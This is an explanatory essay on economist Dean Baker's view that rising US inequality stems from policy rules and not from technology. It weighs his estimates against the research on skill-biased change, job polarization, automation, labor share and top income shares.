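# Dean Baker on inequality as a product of policy rather than technology

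## Who is Dean Baker, and what does he say caused rising inequality?

Dean Baker is an American economist who argues that income inequality in the United States rose because governments wrote market rules that favor high earners, not because of new technology. He co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank, in 1999, according to his website, *Dean Baker*. Before that he taught at Bucknell University and worked at the Economic Policy Institute. He wrote a weekly commentary on economic journalism from 1996 to 2006, according to CEPR's profile, *Dean Baker*. His blog, Beat the Press, is also about economic journalism. He explains his account of inequality at length in *Rigged* (2016), which CEPR published under a license that lets anyone copy it.

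According to Baker, US income has shifted from most workers to the highest earners since about 1980, which he calls upward redistribution. He disputes two well-known theories that technology caused this shift.

One explanation is skill-biased technological change, in which new technology raises demand for educated workers faster than their supply grows, so their pay rises faster than everyone else's. Suppose an engineering firm buys design software. Engineers who can use it get far more done, while the firm's cleaners get no more done than before. If colleges turn out too few engineers, firms bid up their salaries.

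The other is job polarization, in which high-wage and low-wage occupations grow at the expense of those in the middle because machines take over routine tasks. Its best-known proponent is David Autor, an economist at MIT. Baker described the mechanism in Solman and Baker's *Rising Inequality* (2013), a column for the PBS NewsHour. Machines replace well-paid factory workers, and when many of them look for jobs in shops and restaurants, wages there fall.

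Baker thinks the evidence goes against these theories, but he also dislikes their political effect. In *The job-killing-robot myth*, a Los Angeles Times op-ed, he wrote that people who blame robots can pity the losers and perhaps help them, but few will want to stand in the way of technical progress. If government action or inaction raised inequality instead, people can try to reverse it.

### The argument in outline

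Baker starts from the premise that markets need rules. Somebody has to define property, enforce contracts and manage the overall level of demand. "Markets are never just given," he wrote in *Rigged*; governments choose the rules, and they could choose others. He argues that since about 1980 their choices have favored people near the top in five areas: policy on inflation and employment, finance, patents and copyrights, the corporate governance that sets chief executives' pay, and the barriers that shield doctors and other professionals from competition. In his view, different rules were available in each area, and he wrote that new ones could undo "much and possibly all" of the upward redistribution.

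An economist who believes in skill-biased change can accept the first steps of Baker's argument, since nobody supposes that contracts enforce themselves. The dispute is over whether the rules shifted toward high earners by enough to account for the rise in inequality. Baker also includes technology in his account. Replying to critics in the Boston Review, he wrote that technological development "is not an autonomous process; it is driven by policy", and he named patent and copyright protection among the policies that drive it. On this view, a new technology can enrich a few people without being an independent cause of inequality, because the law determines who owns it.

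### Rent and the counterfeiter

Baker's argument centers on rent. A worker who would do a job for $10 an hour but gets $15 could be said to earn a rent of $5, according to an example in *What are the factors behind high economic rents?* from the research organization Equitable Growth. Baker defines rent more broadly in *The Upward Redistribution of Income* (2015), a CEPR working paper, as any income above what the same economic purpose would require under different institutions. He therefore compares a chief executive's pay with what an equally able person would work just as hard for at a company with different governance, rather than with the least the current executive would accept.

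Suppose a drug sells for $200 under patent and would sell for $20 in a free market. Someone would still have to pay for the research that the patent now finances, so the rent in Baker's sense is the $180 difference minus the cost of funding equally good research in some cheaper way. Any estimate of such a rent therefore depends partly on how well an untried way of funding research would work, and a reader who doubts it would work well will see a smaller rent or none.

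To explain why rents cost other people money, Baker imagines a man who prints $1 billion a year in perfect counterfeit bills. The man produces nothing, so everything he buys is something that others can no longer have, even though he looks like an asset to the economy because he employs builders and gardeners, buys boats, and perhaps pays for children's health care. In an economy at full employment (the lowest unemployment it can sustain without accelerating inflation), his spending bids up wages and prices. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responds by raising interest rates, which in effect taxes other people, who build fewer houses and buy less. Baker allows an exception when the economy has idle workers, because the counterfeiter's spending then does good by putting some of them to work.

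Most high earners produce something, as Baker says, so the comparison is a matter of degree. A chief executive who gets $30 million and adds $30 million to the economy's output takes nothing from anyone. If someone else would do the job as well for $10 million, the other $20 million comes from the rest of the population.

Baker concludes that cutting the rents of high earners would raise most workers' real wages, mainly through lower prices. This assumes that companies would pass their savings on to customers rather than keep them as profit. His defense of that assumption depends on a factual claim about profits being correct.

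### How far did top incomes rise?

*Rigged* reports that the top 1 percent of tax filers received 7.7 percent of income in 1973, the low point of the postwar decades. Their share rose to 8.2 percent in 1980, 13.0 percent in 1990 and 18.3 percent in 2007. Baker calculated that the gain, roughly ten percentage points of all income, would be enough to raise the income of everyone in the bottom 90 percent by more than a fifth.

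These figures come from tax returns. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, gave two reasons why such data overstate the rise. Before 1986, the top tax rate was higher for individuals than for corporations, so rich owners had reason to leave profits inside their companies, where they did not appear on personal returns. The tax reform of that year reversed the incentive, and much business income moved onto the owners' returns. Some of the apparent jump in top incomes was therefore income that personal returns had not shown before. Marriage also declined, mostly among people with lower and middle incomes. More single adults then filed separately, which increased the number of returns and therefore the number that make up the top 1 percent.

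Auten, then at the US Treasury, and Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, corrected for both and added the income missing from tax returns, which is about 40 percent of national income. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman had earlier built a rival series on the same principle, and they defended it in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2026). The table compares the results. The 1979 levels for the two national-income series are calculated from the gaps and rises that the two teams report.

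| Top 1 percent's share of income before tax | 1979 | 2019 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income on tax returns, without capital gains | 8.0% | 17.6% | 9.6 |
| National income, Piketty and colleagues | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| Household income, Congressional Budget Office | 9% | 16% | 7 |
| National income, Auten and Splinter | 9.4% | 13.8% | 4.4 |

Piketty and his colleagues agree with Auten and Splinter that the top share of income reported on tax returns rose steeply, but the two teams disagree about who receives the income that returns leave out. The largest single item comes from partnerships, which can write off buildings and equipment for tax purposes faster than these assets wear out. The excess write-offs hid income worth 2.2 percent of national income in 2019. Piketty and his colleagues assign 65 percent of it to the top 1 percent, while Auten and Splinter assign only 11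 percent. This difference changes the top 1 percent's share by 1.2 percentage points.

Piketty and colleagues have the better case on this item. They show that partnerships account for all of the excess, whereas Auten and Splinter distribute most of it in proportion to the deductions of sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers, who are much less rich. When Piketty and colleagues varied their own assumptions about ownership, the top 1 percent still received between 55 and 72 percent of the hidden income. Other items have no such answer. For example, nobody can observe who benefits from defense spending, but both teams have to allocate it in their after-tax series. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, reviewed the dispute before the latest reply appeared and declined to call any series right or wrong. They also noted that Piketty and colleagues had mistakenly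 counted some transfers between retirement accounts as new income in their original series, an error they later corrected.

The before-tax figures matter most for Baker's claim because it is about what markets pay out. Every method in the table shows a rise in inequality, but the rise may be close to the ten points he cites or less than half of that. His remark that most workers have seen little improvement in living standards is also open to challenge. Piketty and colleagues found almost no growth in the real before-tax income of the bottom half between 1979 and 2019, but Auten and Splinter put the growth at more than a third.

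### Did the money go to high earners or to profits?

Baker also points to the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to owners of capital. In his 2015 paper, he calculated that the labor share in corporations was 78.3 percent in the 1976–79 business cycle and 78.0 percent in the 2001–07 cycle. Companies as a whole therefore paid employees nearly the same share of their income in both periods, but divided it differently among them. A chief executive's salary and a trader's bonus count as labor income just as a cashier's wage does, so the labor share can hold steady while pay moves from the cashier to the executive.

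Baker concluded that Piketty's explanation of inequality, a growing share of income going to capital, did not apply to the United States. He also inferred that competition was working much as before, since lower wages for ordinary workers had led to lower prices rather than higher profits. He therefore expects that lower pay at the top would also lead to lower prices.

The figures cover only corporations. Baker left out other businesses because they are a smaller part of the economy and because their income is hard to divide between labor and capital. This choice is reasonable, but it excludes partnerships, where some top earners get a good deal of their income. A law partner's share of the firm's earnings is partly wage and partly profit, and Baker's series includes neither.

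By Baker's figures, the corporate labor share fell after the financial crisis to 72.9 percent in 2013 and had recovered to 74.7 percent by early 2015. He blamed the drop on the weak job market and thought it reasonable to expect that labor would regain much, if not all, of its lost share as unemployment fell.

On broader measures, the labor share has since fallen, reaching a record low by mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said the decline began in 2001, after a long postwar period between 60 and 65 percent, in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, while corporate profits were a record share, according to International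 Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the pattern holds, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

The levels are not comparable with Baker's, because he counts only corporations and subtracts depreciation and indirect taxes before calculating the share, but the direction of change can be compared. His statement that the money went to high earners and not to profits fits corporations between the late 1970s and 2007, but not the economy of 2026, in which profits have gained as well. Higher profits could still be rents in his sense, if patents or weak competition law produce them. But his argument that companies pass on their savings relied on a stable profit share, so it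 is weaker now than when he made it.

### Why change the rules instead of taxing the rich?

Many economists who worry about inequality would let markets distribute income and then use taxes and benefits to even it out. In the Boston Review exchange, the economist Daron Acemoglu called for a stronger welfare state and retraining for displaced workers. Baker agreed, but gave three reasons not to rely on that approach.

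Taxes and transfers have economic costs, though Baker thinks conservatives exaggerate them. Changing the rules can avoid these costs and may even bring a gain. For example, if a patent keeps a drug's price at ten times its free-market level, financing research another way could both make patients better off and reduce inequality.

He also argued that taxes can offset only so much. If the rules keep pushing more before-tax income to the top, the government must redistribute more and more just to keep after-tax inequality from rising. How close the United States has come to that limit depends on which estimates are used. In Auten and Splinter's series, the top 1 percent's share rose by 4.4 points before tax but only 1.4 points after taxes and government spending, which suggests that government offset about two-thirds of the rise. That result comes partly from their decision to credit half of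 public services equally to every person. In the series by Piketty and colleagues, the after-tax share rose by 6.6 points, and government offset only about a fifth of the before-tax rise.

Baker's remaining reason for seeking another route is that higher taxes and more generous benefits face strong political opposition in the United States. The same opposition may well block his route too. *Must-Read*, a commentary that Equitable Growth published, objected that Piketty would regard the power of the rich to manipulate property rights and markets as "intrinsic to capitalism". Baker himself says trade rules protect doctors and lawyers because these professionals have more political power than autoworkers. People with enough influence to write a rule usually have enough to keep it. Unlike tax increases, however, several of Baker's proposals would remove protections and lower prices, so he can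 defend them on the free-market grounds that his opponents claim as their own.

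## Did technology cause the rise in wage inequality?

If technology produced most of the rise in US inequality, changing the rules that Baker blames would reverse only a small part of it. Economists have tested the technological explanations mainly on hourly wages, comparing the 10th percentile (the wage that a tenth of workers fall below), the median and the 90th percentile. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile widened sharply in the 1980s, stopped widening around 1987 and later narrowed a little. The gap between the 90th percentile and the median kept growing.

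### The job polarization model

The original theory of skill-biased technological change, which divides workers into those with college degrees and those without, fits the 1980s but not the years after. If demand for skill had kept rising, middle earners should have kept pulling away from low earners, who have less schooling, but they stopped. Demand for graduates also seemed to slow in the early 1990s, just as computers were spreading. The theory also implies that new technology raises everyone's wages, though unequally, but the real wages of less-educated workers fell for long periods.

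Autor and several co-authors, including his MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu, therefore built a model around tasks instead of schooling. Computers are good at work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, so they replace people who do it. They make lawyers, doctors and managers, whose work is more abstract, more productive. They have little effect on the work of cleaners and cooks. Since routine jobs mostly paid middling wages, employment should shift toward high- and low-paid jobs, and wages at the top and bottom should then rise relative to the middle.

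The usual evidence for the technology explanation is a chart that ranks occupations by their average wage in 1980 and shows how each one's share of employment changed. For 1980 to 2005 as a whole, the line is U-shaped. Wages in the 1990s also moved roughly as the model predicts.

### Did wages follow jobs?

Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, tested each step in the argument from jobs to wages, and Baker relies on their results. They are not independent of him, since John Schmitt was his colleague at CEPR and the other two worked at his former employer, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). But they used data and programs that Autor gave them and kept his classification of occupations.

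Earlier studies mostly used the census, which comes once a decade. Mishel and his co-authors added the Current Population Survey, a government household survey that measures hourly wages better and provides annual figures. They followed more than 250 occupations from 1979 to 2007. The official list of occupations changed in 1983 and 2003, which created false jumps in the data, so they smoothed these out using the years on either side.

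They found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, long before inequality rose, and that their share of employment fell by about 4.5 percentage points per decade after 1979. Wage inequality changed much more abruptly. Among women, the median wage rose from 1.47 times the 10th-percentile wage in 1979 to 1.91 times in 1988, and then the gap stopped growing. As Schmitt (2013) argued on CEPR's blog, the steady decline of middle-wage occupations is hard to blame for these shifts in wage inequality.

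This is a good argument against polarization but a weaker one against skill-biased change, whose effect on wages also depends on the supply of graduates. That supply began to grow more slowly in the early 1980s. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, an EPI report, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) accept that slower supply growth explains most of the rise in graduates' relative pay in the 1980s and 1990s. They count this against the technological explanation. But if technology kept raising demand for graduates faster than their supply grew, both contributed.

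Wages in the 2000s are harder to explain with Autor's model. Employment grew in low-wage occupations but not in high-wage ones, so the U-shaped pattern of job growth had become L-shaped. Under the model, low earners should have gained on the middle, and high earners should not have pulled away. In EPI's *Job polarization in the 2000s?*, Schmitt reported that between 2000 and 2007 real wages instead rose 2.6 percent at the 10th percentile, 2.5 percent at the median and 7.6 percent at the 90th percentile.

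Mishel and his co-authors also looked for a direct link between the growth of occupations and their pay. Changes in employment shares explained about 1 percent of the variation in occupational wage growth in the 1980s and even less in the 1990s. This does not rule out the model, because displaced workers can crowd into an occupation and lower its pay even as it grows.

Their strongest evidence against the model is that most of the rise in wage inequality from 1989 to 2007 came from widening gaps among people in the same occupation, which a theory about the growth and decline of occupations does not explain. Differences between occupations explained 32.7 percent of the rise in the variance of men's wages (a measure of how spread out they are) from 1989 to 2000, and 17.0 percent from 2000 to 2007. For women the figures were 6.0 and 9.9 percent.

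The figures for the 1990s are probably too low, because a redesign of the survey in 1994 coincided with a sudden drop in the share of wage variation that occupations explained. In the 1980s, when the gap between middle and low earners grew fastest, that share rose by 6.3 percentage points for men. The evidence against polarization is therefore much stronger for the years after 1989.

### Is the job market still polarizing?

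Autor revised his account in a 2014 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference. He found no relative growth in the highest-paid fifth of occupations between 1999 and 2007, and wrote that the U had come to resemble "a downward ramp". He still thought computers had polarized employment, but he no longer expected this to polarize wages "except in tight labor markets", when employers are short of staff. At other times, displaced workers can move into low-wage service jobs, which need little training, and hold wages down.

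In EPI's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Mishel welcomed Autor's revision but thought it left too much unexplained. Pay in low-wage occupations kept pace with pay in middle-wage occupations in the 1980s, did much better in the 1990s and did much worse in the 2000s. Mishel doubted that the movement of displaced workers could explain this pattern. Autor's revision still helps Baker, because it makes the effect of computers on low wages depend on unemployment, which policy can influence.

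In *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019), Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn questioned whether employment had polarized. They sorted workers by their own real wages rather than by the average wage in their occupation. The middle group shrank and the bottom group shrank slightly, while the top group grew strongly. This suggests that the decline of the middle mostly reflects growth in better-paid work, which is evidence against polarization but is also hard to reconcile with Baker's view that most workers have gained little.

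David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) that the job market had stopped polarizing. Low-paid and middle-paid occupations were both losing employment share, while highly paid ones were gaining it. This shift toward highly paid jobs looks more like what the original skill-biased theory predicts, but graduates' pay advantage has not grown to match. Bivens and Zipperer found it essentially unchanged after 2010.

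### Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate

Autor now treats polarization as one of four successive frameworks for thinking about technology and wages, according to Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*. A later one is a race between automation, which takes tasks from workers, and new tasks that give them work. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed this approach and provide the strongest evidence against Baker.

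In their model, a group of workers earns its living from the tasks it does better or more cheaply than machines or other workers. When a machine takes over some of those tasks, demand for the group's labor falls. Its members then compete for other work, which can push down wages there too. The cost saving raises output and therefore demand for labor in general, but if the saving is small, the displaced group can end up poorer in absolute terms.

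Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, divided the workforce into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age, sex and ethnicity. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken, based on which industries employed the group, how far labor's share of income had fallen in those industries, and how heavily the group specialized in routine jobs. For example, if a group earned 40 percent of its wages in an industry where automation cut labor's share by 20 percent, and its members were one and a half times as likely as the industry's average worker to do routine jobs, its loss of tasks would be 0.4 × 1.5 × 20, or 12 percent.

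Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage gaps between groups from 1980 to 2016 to this loss of tasks. They found no major role for market power or the decline of unions. Their result does not depend on a U-shaped pattern across occupations, or on pay following employment across occupations, so most of the 2013 criticisms of Autor's model do not apply to it.

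But it leaves out inequality within groups. In EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, Josh Bivens and Mishel estimate that about 60 percent of the rise in wage inequality occurred among workers with the same level of education. If the same share occurred within the 500 groups, automation would account for only 20 to 28 percent of the total rise. The figure may be higher, since these groups are much narrower than levels of education.

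Neither EPI paper directly addresses the 50 to 70 percent estimate. Bivens and Zipperer object more generally that technological explanations assume competitive labor markets, in which supply and demand set wages. Because changing jobs is hard, employers have some power to choose what they pay, so a weaker union or a lower minimum wage can reduce pay without any change in technology. Researchers who assume employers lack this power will tend to attribute its effects to technology.

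The objection has less force against Acemoglu and Restrepo's newest paper, which allows for some workers earning more than similar people elsewhere. Dizikes (2026) reported in *Study*, an MIT News article on the paper, that firms had often automated these better-paid workers' jobs first because replacing them saved the most money. Acemoglu and Restrepo now attribute 52 percent of the growth in inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016 to automation, including about 10 percentage points from the loss of these wage premiums. Such premiums are rents in Baker's sense, but in this case ordinary workers were losing them.

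### The productivity test

Baker has a simpler argument against blaming technology. If machines were replacing workers quickly, the same output would take fewer hours of work, so output per hour would rise quickly. In a blog post, Baker put productivity growth at 3.0 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and again from 1995 to 2005, but at only 1.3 percent since 2005. Ten years of growth at 3.0 percent lets an economy produce its original output with 26 percent fewer hours, compared with 12 percent fewer at 1.3 percent. By this measure, technology was saving labor about twice as fast in the postwar decades, when median wages rose and wage inequality did not, as it has since 2005.

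The test builds on older ideas. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1994 Mishel and Jared Bernstein argued that because technology had been changing work throughout the century, it could explain a rise in inequality only if its effects had sped up. The same year, David Howell pointed out that wage inequality had risen fastest between 1979 and 1982, before personal computers had transformed workplaces.

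Bivens and Mishel added investment to the test, because firms cannot automate without buying equipment or software. Their figures show average growth per year.

| Period | Output per hour | Capital stock | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| 1973–95 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 2002–07 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| 2007–16 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

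The main objection is that a machine can displace many workers while saving very little. Suppose a call center employs 100 people at $20 an hour, and an automated service can replace 50 of them for $19 an hour each, including the supplier's own labor and equipment. Half the jobs disappear, but the center saves only $50 on an hourly wage bill of $2,000, or 2.5 percent. If the service cost $5 an hour per worker replaced, the center would save $750 an hour with the same job losses. One can therefore infer little about the gain in productivity from the number of workers displaced, or vice versa.

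Output can even fall. Suppose the 50 workers earn $20 an hour at the center but could produce only $16 an hour in the other jobs open to them. The center still saves $50 an hour by automating. But the service costs $950 an hour, and the workers it frees produce only $800 an hour elsewhere, a loss of $150. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation aimed at workers with such wage premiums canceled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation between 1980 and 2016.

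Their argument seriously weakens Baker's test for the 1980s and early 1990s. Productivity grew slowly then, but investment in computers grew faster than it had in the postwar boom, so the two signs of automation conflict. The test is more convincing after 2002, when investment slowed along with productivity growth, because firms automating heavily, even wastefully, would still have had to buy the machines. Meanwhile, the gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew faster after 2000 than before.

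Baker often uses his test against the claim that robots will soon make workers in general unnecessary, and it works best for that purpose. It is less useful for deciding whether machines lowered one group's pay relative to another's, because that can happen at almost any rate of productivity growth.

### Factory jobs and the choice of technology

Baker and Acemoglu discussed the question in a January 2017 Boston Review forum. Acemoglu called technology "the more potent source of change" in a comparison with globalization, not with all the policies on Baker's list. He also blamed deregulation, the falling real value of the minimum wage and Wall Street's political influence.

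Like Baker, the economist Susan Houseman blamed trade for much of the loss of factory jobs. Manufacturing employment fell by 22 percent between 1998 and 2007, while factory output grew strongly in official figures. Many economists inferred that machines had replaced the workers. Houseman showed that the growth came almost entirely from the computer industry, which makes up about 15 percent of manufacturing. Statisticians count a better computer as more output. Manufacturing output rose about 40 percent from 1997 to 2015 with computers included and only 8 percent without them.

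Houseman's figures remove the main evidence for a sudden burst of factory automation after 2000, but they do not show that automation stopped. She described continued automation combined with weak output, and thought foreign competition had probably made some industries automate sooner.

Another participant, the MIT economist Michael Piore (2017), questioned whether technology was an independent cause, because federally funded research had driven the major advances in computing, telecommunications and biotechnology, and the Defense Department was investing heavily in robotics. Piore also thought predictions about skills could be self-fulfilling. Managers who expect new technology to require graduates invest in technology that does, even though inventions such as the digital calculator reduced the skill some jobs needed.

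Baker agreed with Piore in his closing reply and called for more open ways of paying for innovation. Acemoglu's position was closer to theirs than his opening suggests. He wrote that the United States had put considerable resources into automating middling jobs and could instead have supported technologies that made those workers more productive. He pointed to German manufacturers, which had raised productivity without cutting as many low- and medium-skill jobs, though inequality still rose sharply in Germany from the early 2000s.

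If Baker and Piore are right, even a large effect of automation would not refute the view that policy caused inequality. But this defense could make Baker's thesis impossible to test, because nearly every modern technology has depended in some way on public research or patent law. To support the thesis, Baker needs to show that a specific alternative policy would have produced technology with more equal effects, and Germany is only a partial example.

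### Wage gaps and the top 1 percent

The two sides also often explain different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the average wages of large groups, such as young men without a high school diploma and older women with graduate degrees. A chief executive's pay barely affects these averages. Baker is mainly concerned with the rise of the top 1 percent, most of whom are well educated, as are many people who earn far less.

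Automation could have caused much of the gap between machine operators and engineers, but that would not explain why some executives now earn hundreds of times as much as either. Bivens and Mishel note that neither the education theory nor the polarization theory explains the gains of the top 1 percent, which they attribute largely to executive pay and the growth of finance. They see no persuasive evidence that rising returns to skill explain either of these.

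Baker argues that even technology fortunes depend on policy. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is rich, he says, because the government will arrest anyone who mass-produces copies of Windows without permission. If anyone could copy it, Gates would have to work for a living, though the software would still be useful.

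## Which policies does Baker blame, and how much income did they shift?

Baker blames some policies, such as high interest rates, for weakening ordinary workers' bargaining power, and others, such as patents, for letting people near the top charge more than they could in a competitive market. His 2015 paper estimates the annual cost of high earners' rents. *Rigged* revises those estimates and adds one for full employment. The table gives both sets in billions of dollars.

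| Policy | How it moves income upward, according to Baker | 2015 paper | *Rigged* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and licensing | Factory workers face foreign competition, while doctors and lawyers do not | 200 (professionals only) | 100–200 (professionals only) |
| Interest rates | Higher unemployment weakens workers' bargaining power | none | 1,115–2,300 |
| Labor law | Weak enforcement lets employers defeat unions | none | none |
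| Finance | Customers pay for trading and services of little value | 277–403 | 460–636 |
| Corporate governance | Boards do not restrain executive pay | 140–210 | 90–145 |
| Patents and copyrights | Legal monopolies raise prices | 462–666 | 217–434 |
| Total | | 1,079–1,479 | 1,982–3,715 |

These figures are rough, as Baker says. His estimate for finance rose by more than half between the paper and the book, while his estimate for patents and copyrights fell by at least a third. Soon afterward, in the Boston Review, he put the waste in finance at only about $200 billion.

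### Why do factory workers face foreign competition when doctors do not?

Baker argues that trade agreements made it as easy as possible for US companies to build factories abroad and ship the goods home, which forced American factory workers to compete with people on far lower wages. Developing countries have many people who could become doctors or lawyers and would work in the United States for less than Americans earn, but the agreements did little to let them in. Foreign doctors still had to complete a residency, a period of supervised hospital training, in the United States. Baker would let them train to US standards abroad and tax their US earnings to pay for training more doctors in their home countries.

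Baker's estimate starts from about 900,000 US doctors earning an average of $250,000. If their average pay fell to $130,000, about the level he gives for other wealthy countries, patients and insurers would save $108 billion a year. He then assumes that opening dentistry, law and other professions to competition would save a similar amount.

Baker expected almost all of this to come from the top 1 percent of households, but his own figures suggest a somewhat smaller share. In his example, professionals outside the top 1 percent lose an average of $15,000 each. Yet US primary care doctors earned an average of $186,600 in 2008, $61,500 more than those in Canada. About a third of US doctors work in primary care, so matching Canadian pay would cut their total pay by roughly $18 billion, and many of their households are probably outside the top 1 percent.

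Acemoglu objected in the Boston Review that the United States can import most medical care only by admitting more doctors. He favored admitting them but doubted that it would change the country's imports much. Even if he is right, immigrant doctors would still compete with American doctors and could lower their pay, which is what matters for inequality.

### Could the United States have reduced its trade deficit?

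The US trade deficit rose from a little over 1 percent of GDP in 1996 to nearly 6 percent by 2005. Baker links this rise to the loss of more than 3 million manufacturing jobs. Acemoglu doubted that trade policy could have prevented the deficit, because a country's trade deficit must roughly match the money flowing in from abroad. If foreigners buy $500 billion more of American shares, bonds and other assets in a year than Americans buy of theirs, the United States must import about $500 billion more than it exports. Foreign demand for US assets was enormous, so he thought a deficit was unavoidable.

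Baker accepted the arithmetic but asked why the money was flowing in. Before the East Asian financial crisis of 1997, developing countries mostly borrowed from rich ones and ran trade deficits, as textbook theory predicts. In response to the crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which Baker says the US Treasury was directing, made the affected countries switch to large trade surpluses so that they could repay their debts. Other governments wanted to avoid needing an IMF rescue, so they built up reserves of dollars. China's reserves peaked at almost $4 trillion in 2014, though by the usual rule of thumb it needed $1 trillion at most.

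Baker has the better explanation of the inflow of foreign money. Acemoglu himself found it remarkable that foreigners kept buying US assets that earned almost no real return. That is odd for private investors but makes sense for governments that want safety or a cheap currency.

It is less clear that Washington could have stopped them. Baker thinks China would have let its currency rise faster if US negotiators had given up other demands, such as stricter enforcement of patents and better access for American banks. Obama administration officials said China would not make concessions on its currency. Baker found this hard to believe, since China had already said it intended to let the currency rise.

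### Interest rates and low-wage workers

When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to prevent inflation, people and companies borrow and spend less, so employers hire fewer workers. Those who lose their jobs are more often cashiers and factory workers than doctors or senior managers. Workers who keep their jobs find it harder to demand a raise.

To show that policy changed, Baker compared actual unemployment with the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of the lowest rate that would not accelerate inflation. Unemployment averaged 0.5 percentage points below that rate from 1949 to 1979 and 0.6 points above it from 1980 to 2007. The later average includes the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve accepted a deep recession to end very high inflation.

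The late 1990s are a good test, because unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in 2000. The figures below, from *Rigged*, show the total change in real hourly wages over each period.

| Period | 20th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–89 | −6.7% | −0.6% | +6.8% |
| 1989–95 | −0.1% | −1.9% | +3.3% |
| 1995–2000 | +11.9% | +7.7% | +8.7% |
| 2000–07 | +1.0% | +2.6% | +7.3% |

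Low-wage workers did best when jobs were plentiful, as Baker's account predicts, though fast productivity growth and the minimum wage increases of 1996 and 1997 also contributed. But workers at the 90th percentile gained slightly on those at the median, and the top 1 percent's share of income on tax returns kept rising during the 1990s, reaching 16.5 percent in 2000. Full employment seems to narrow the gap between the bottom and the middle without stopping the top from pulling further ahead.

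Low wages also rose faster than high ones after the pandemic, when employers struggled to fill jobs. But in 2022 inflation reached its highest rate in four decades, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply. Central bankers worry that full employment will lead to inflation like this, but disrupted supplies caused part of the 2022 increase, so it doesn't prove that full employment is too risky.

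The largest estimate in *Rigged*, $2.3 trillion for full employment, measures lost output rather than income shifted from workers to the rich. It is the gap between US output in 2015 and what the Congressional Budget Office had projected in 2008, before the severity of the recession was clear. Baker's low estimate assumes that better policy could close about half of this gap. The other estimates in *Rigged* add up to between $867 billion and $1,415 billion.

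### Did labor law weaken the unions?

Baker calls the weakening of unions "perhaps the most deliberate policy on the list", though he puts no dollar figure on it. The National Labor Relations Board can order a company to rehire workers it illegally fired for organizing a union. Under President Reagan, the board was understaffed and built up a long backlog of cases. If a case takes two years, the organizing campaign is usually over before the workers return. Reagan also fired striking air traffic controllers, and private employers then began replacing strikers, which had long been legal but rare. Union membership fell from just over 20 percent of workers around 1980 to just over 11 percent in 2015.

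Baker points to Canada to show that this decline in union membership was avoidable. Canada has a similar economy but labor law that is friendlier to unions. By his figures, about 30 percent of its workers are in unions, only a few percentage points less than in the 1970s, and inequality has risen less there.

However, that rate includes government employees, most of whom are unionized in Canada. Among private-sector workers, the rate is roughly 15 percent in Canada and 6 percent in the United States, and it has fallen in both countries since the 1980s. Canada's friendlier labor laws probably explain some of the gap, but they did not prevent the decline there.

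Baker also doubts that stronger unions would be enough. If unions win raises while high earners protect their own incomes, prices rise and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which puts other workers out of their jobs. He therefore thinks broad wage growth requires lower incomes at the top.

In *Rigged*, Baker goes further and says that the purpose of the policies behind rising inequality was "to redistribute income upward". He wrote in the Boston Review that trade deals had held down wages "by design". Companies that illegally fired union organizers surely meant to weaken unions. But a central banker who raises interest rates may only want to stop inflation, even knowing that wages will suffer, and a legislator who votes for longer patents may want more research. Baker also writes that the United States "inadvertently" created a benefits system that encourages long working hours,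 which he thinks adds to inequality. His main argument does not depend on intent, because governments can also change rules that raised inequality by accident.

### Finance

Baker compares finance to trucking. Both are essential, but nobody wants more trucks than are needed to deliver the goods. Securities and commodities trading grew from 0.49 percent of GDP in 1970 to 2.03 percent in 2015, although computers had made each trade far cheaper. Some traders now make fortunes by trading a fraction of a second before everyone else, which he thinks does almost nothing for the rest of the economy.

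Baker would put a small tax on each financial trade, such as 0.1 percent on shares. He used a Tax Policy Center study to estimate that the tax would cut the industry's trading revenue by $75 billion a year. He concedes that the tax could also make it more expensive for companies to raise money. Investors may accept lower returns on assets that cost little to trade, and the tax would raise that cost.

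Baker also counts the advantage that large banks have because lenders expect the government to rescue them, using an IMF estimate of $25 billion to $50 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that this advantage had shrunk to zero by 2014. Baker discounts that finding because the same method showed no advantage in 2006, shortly before the bailouts.

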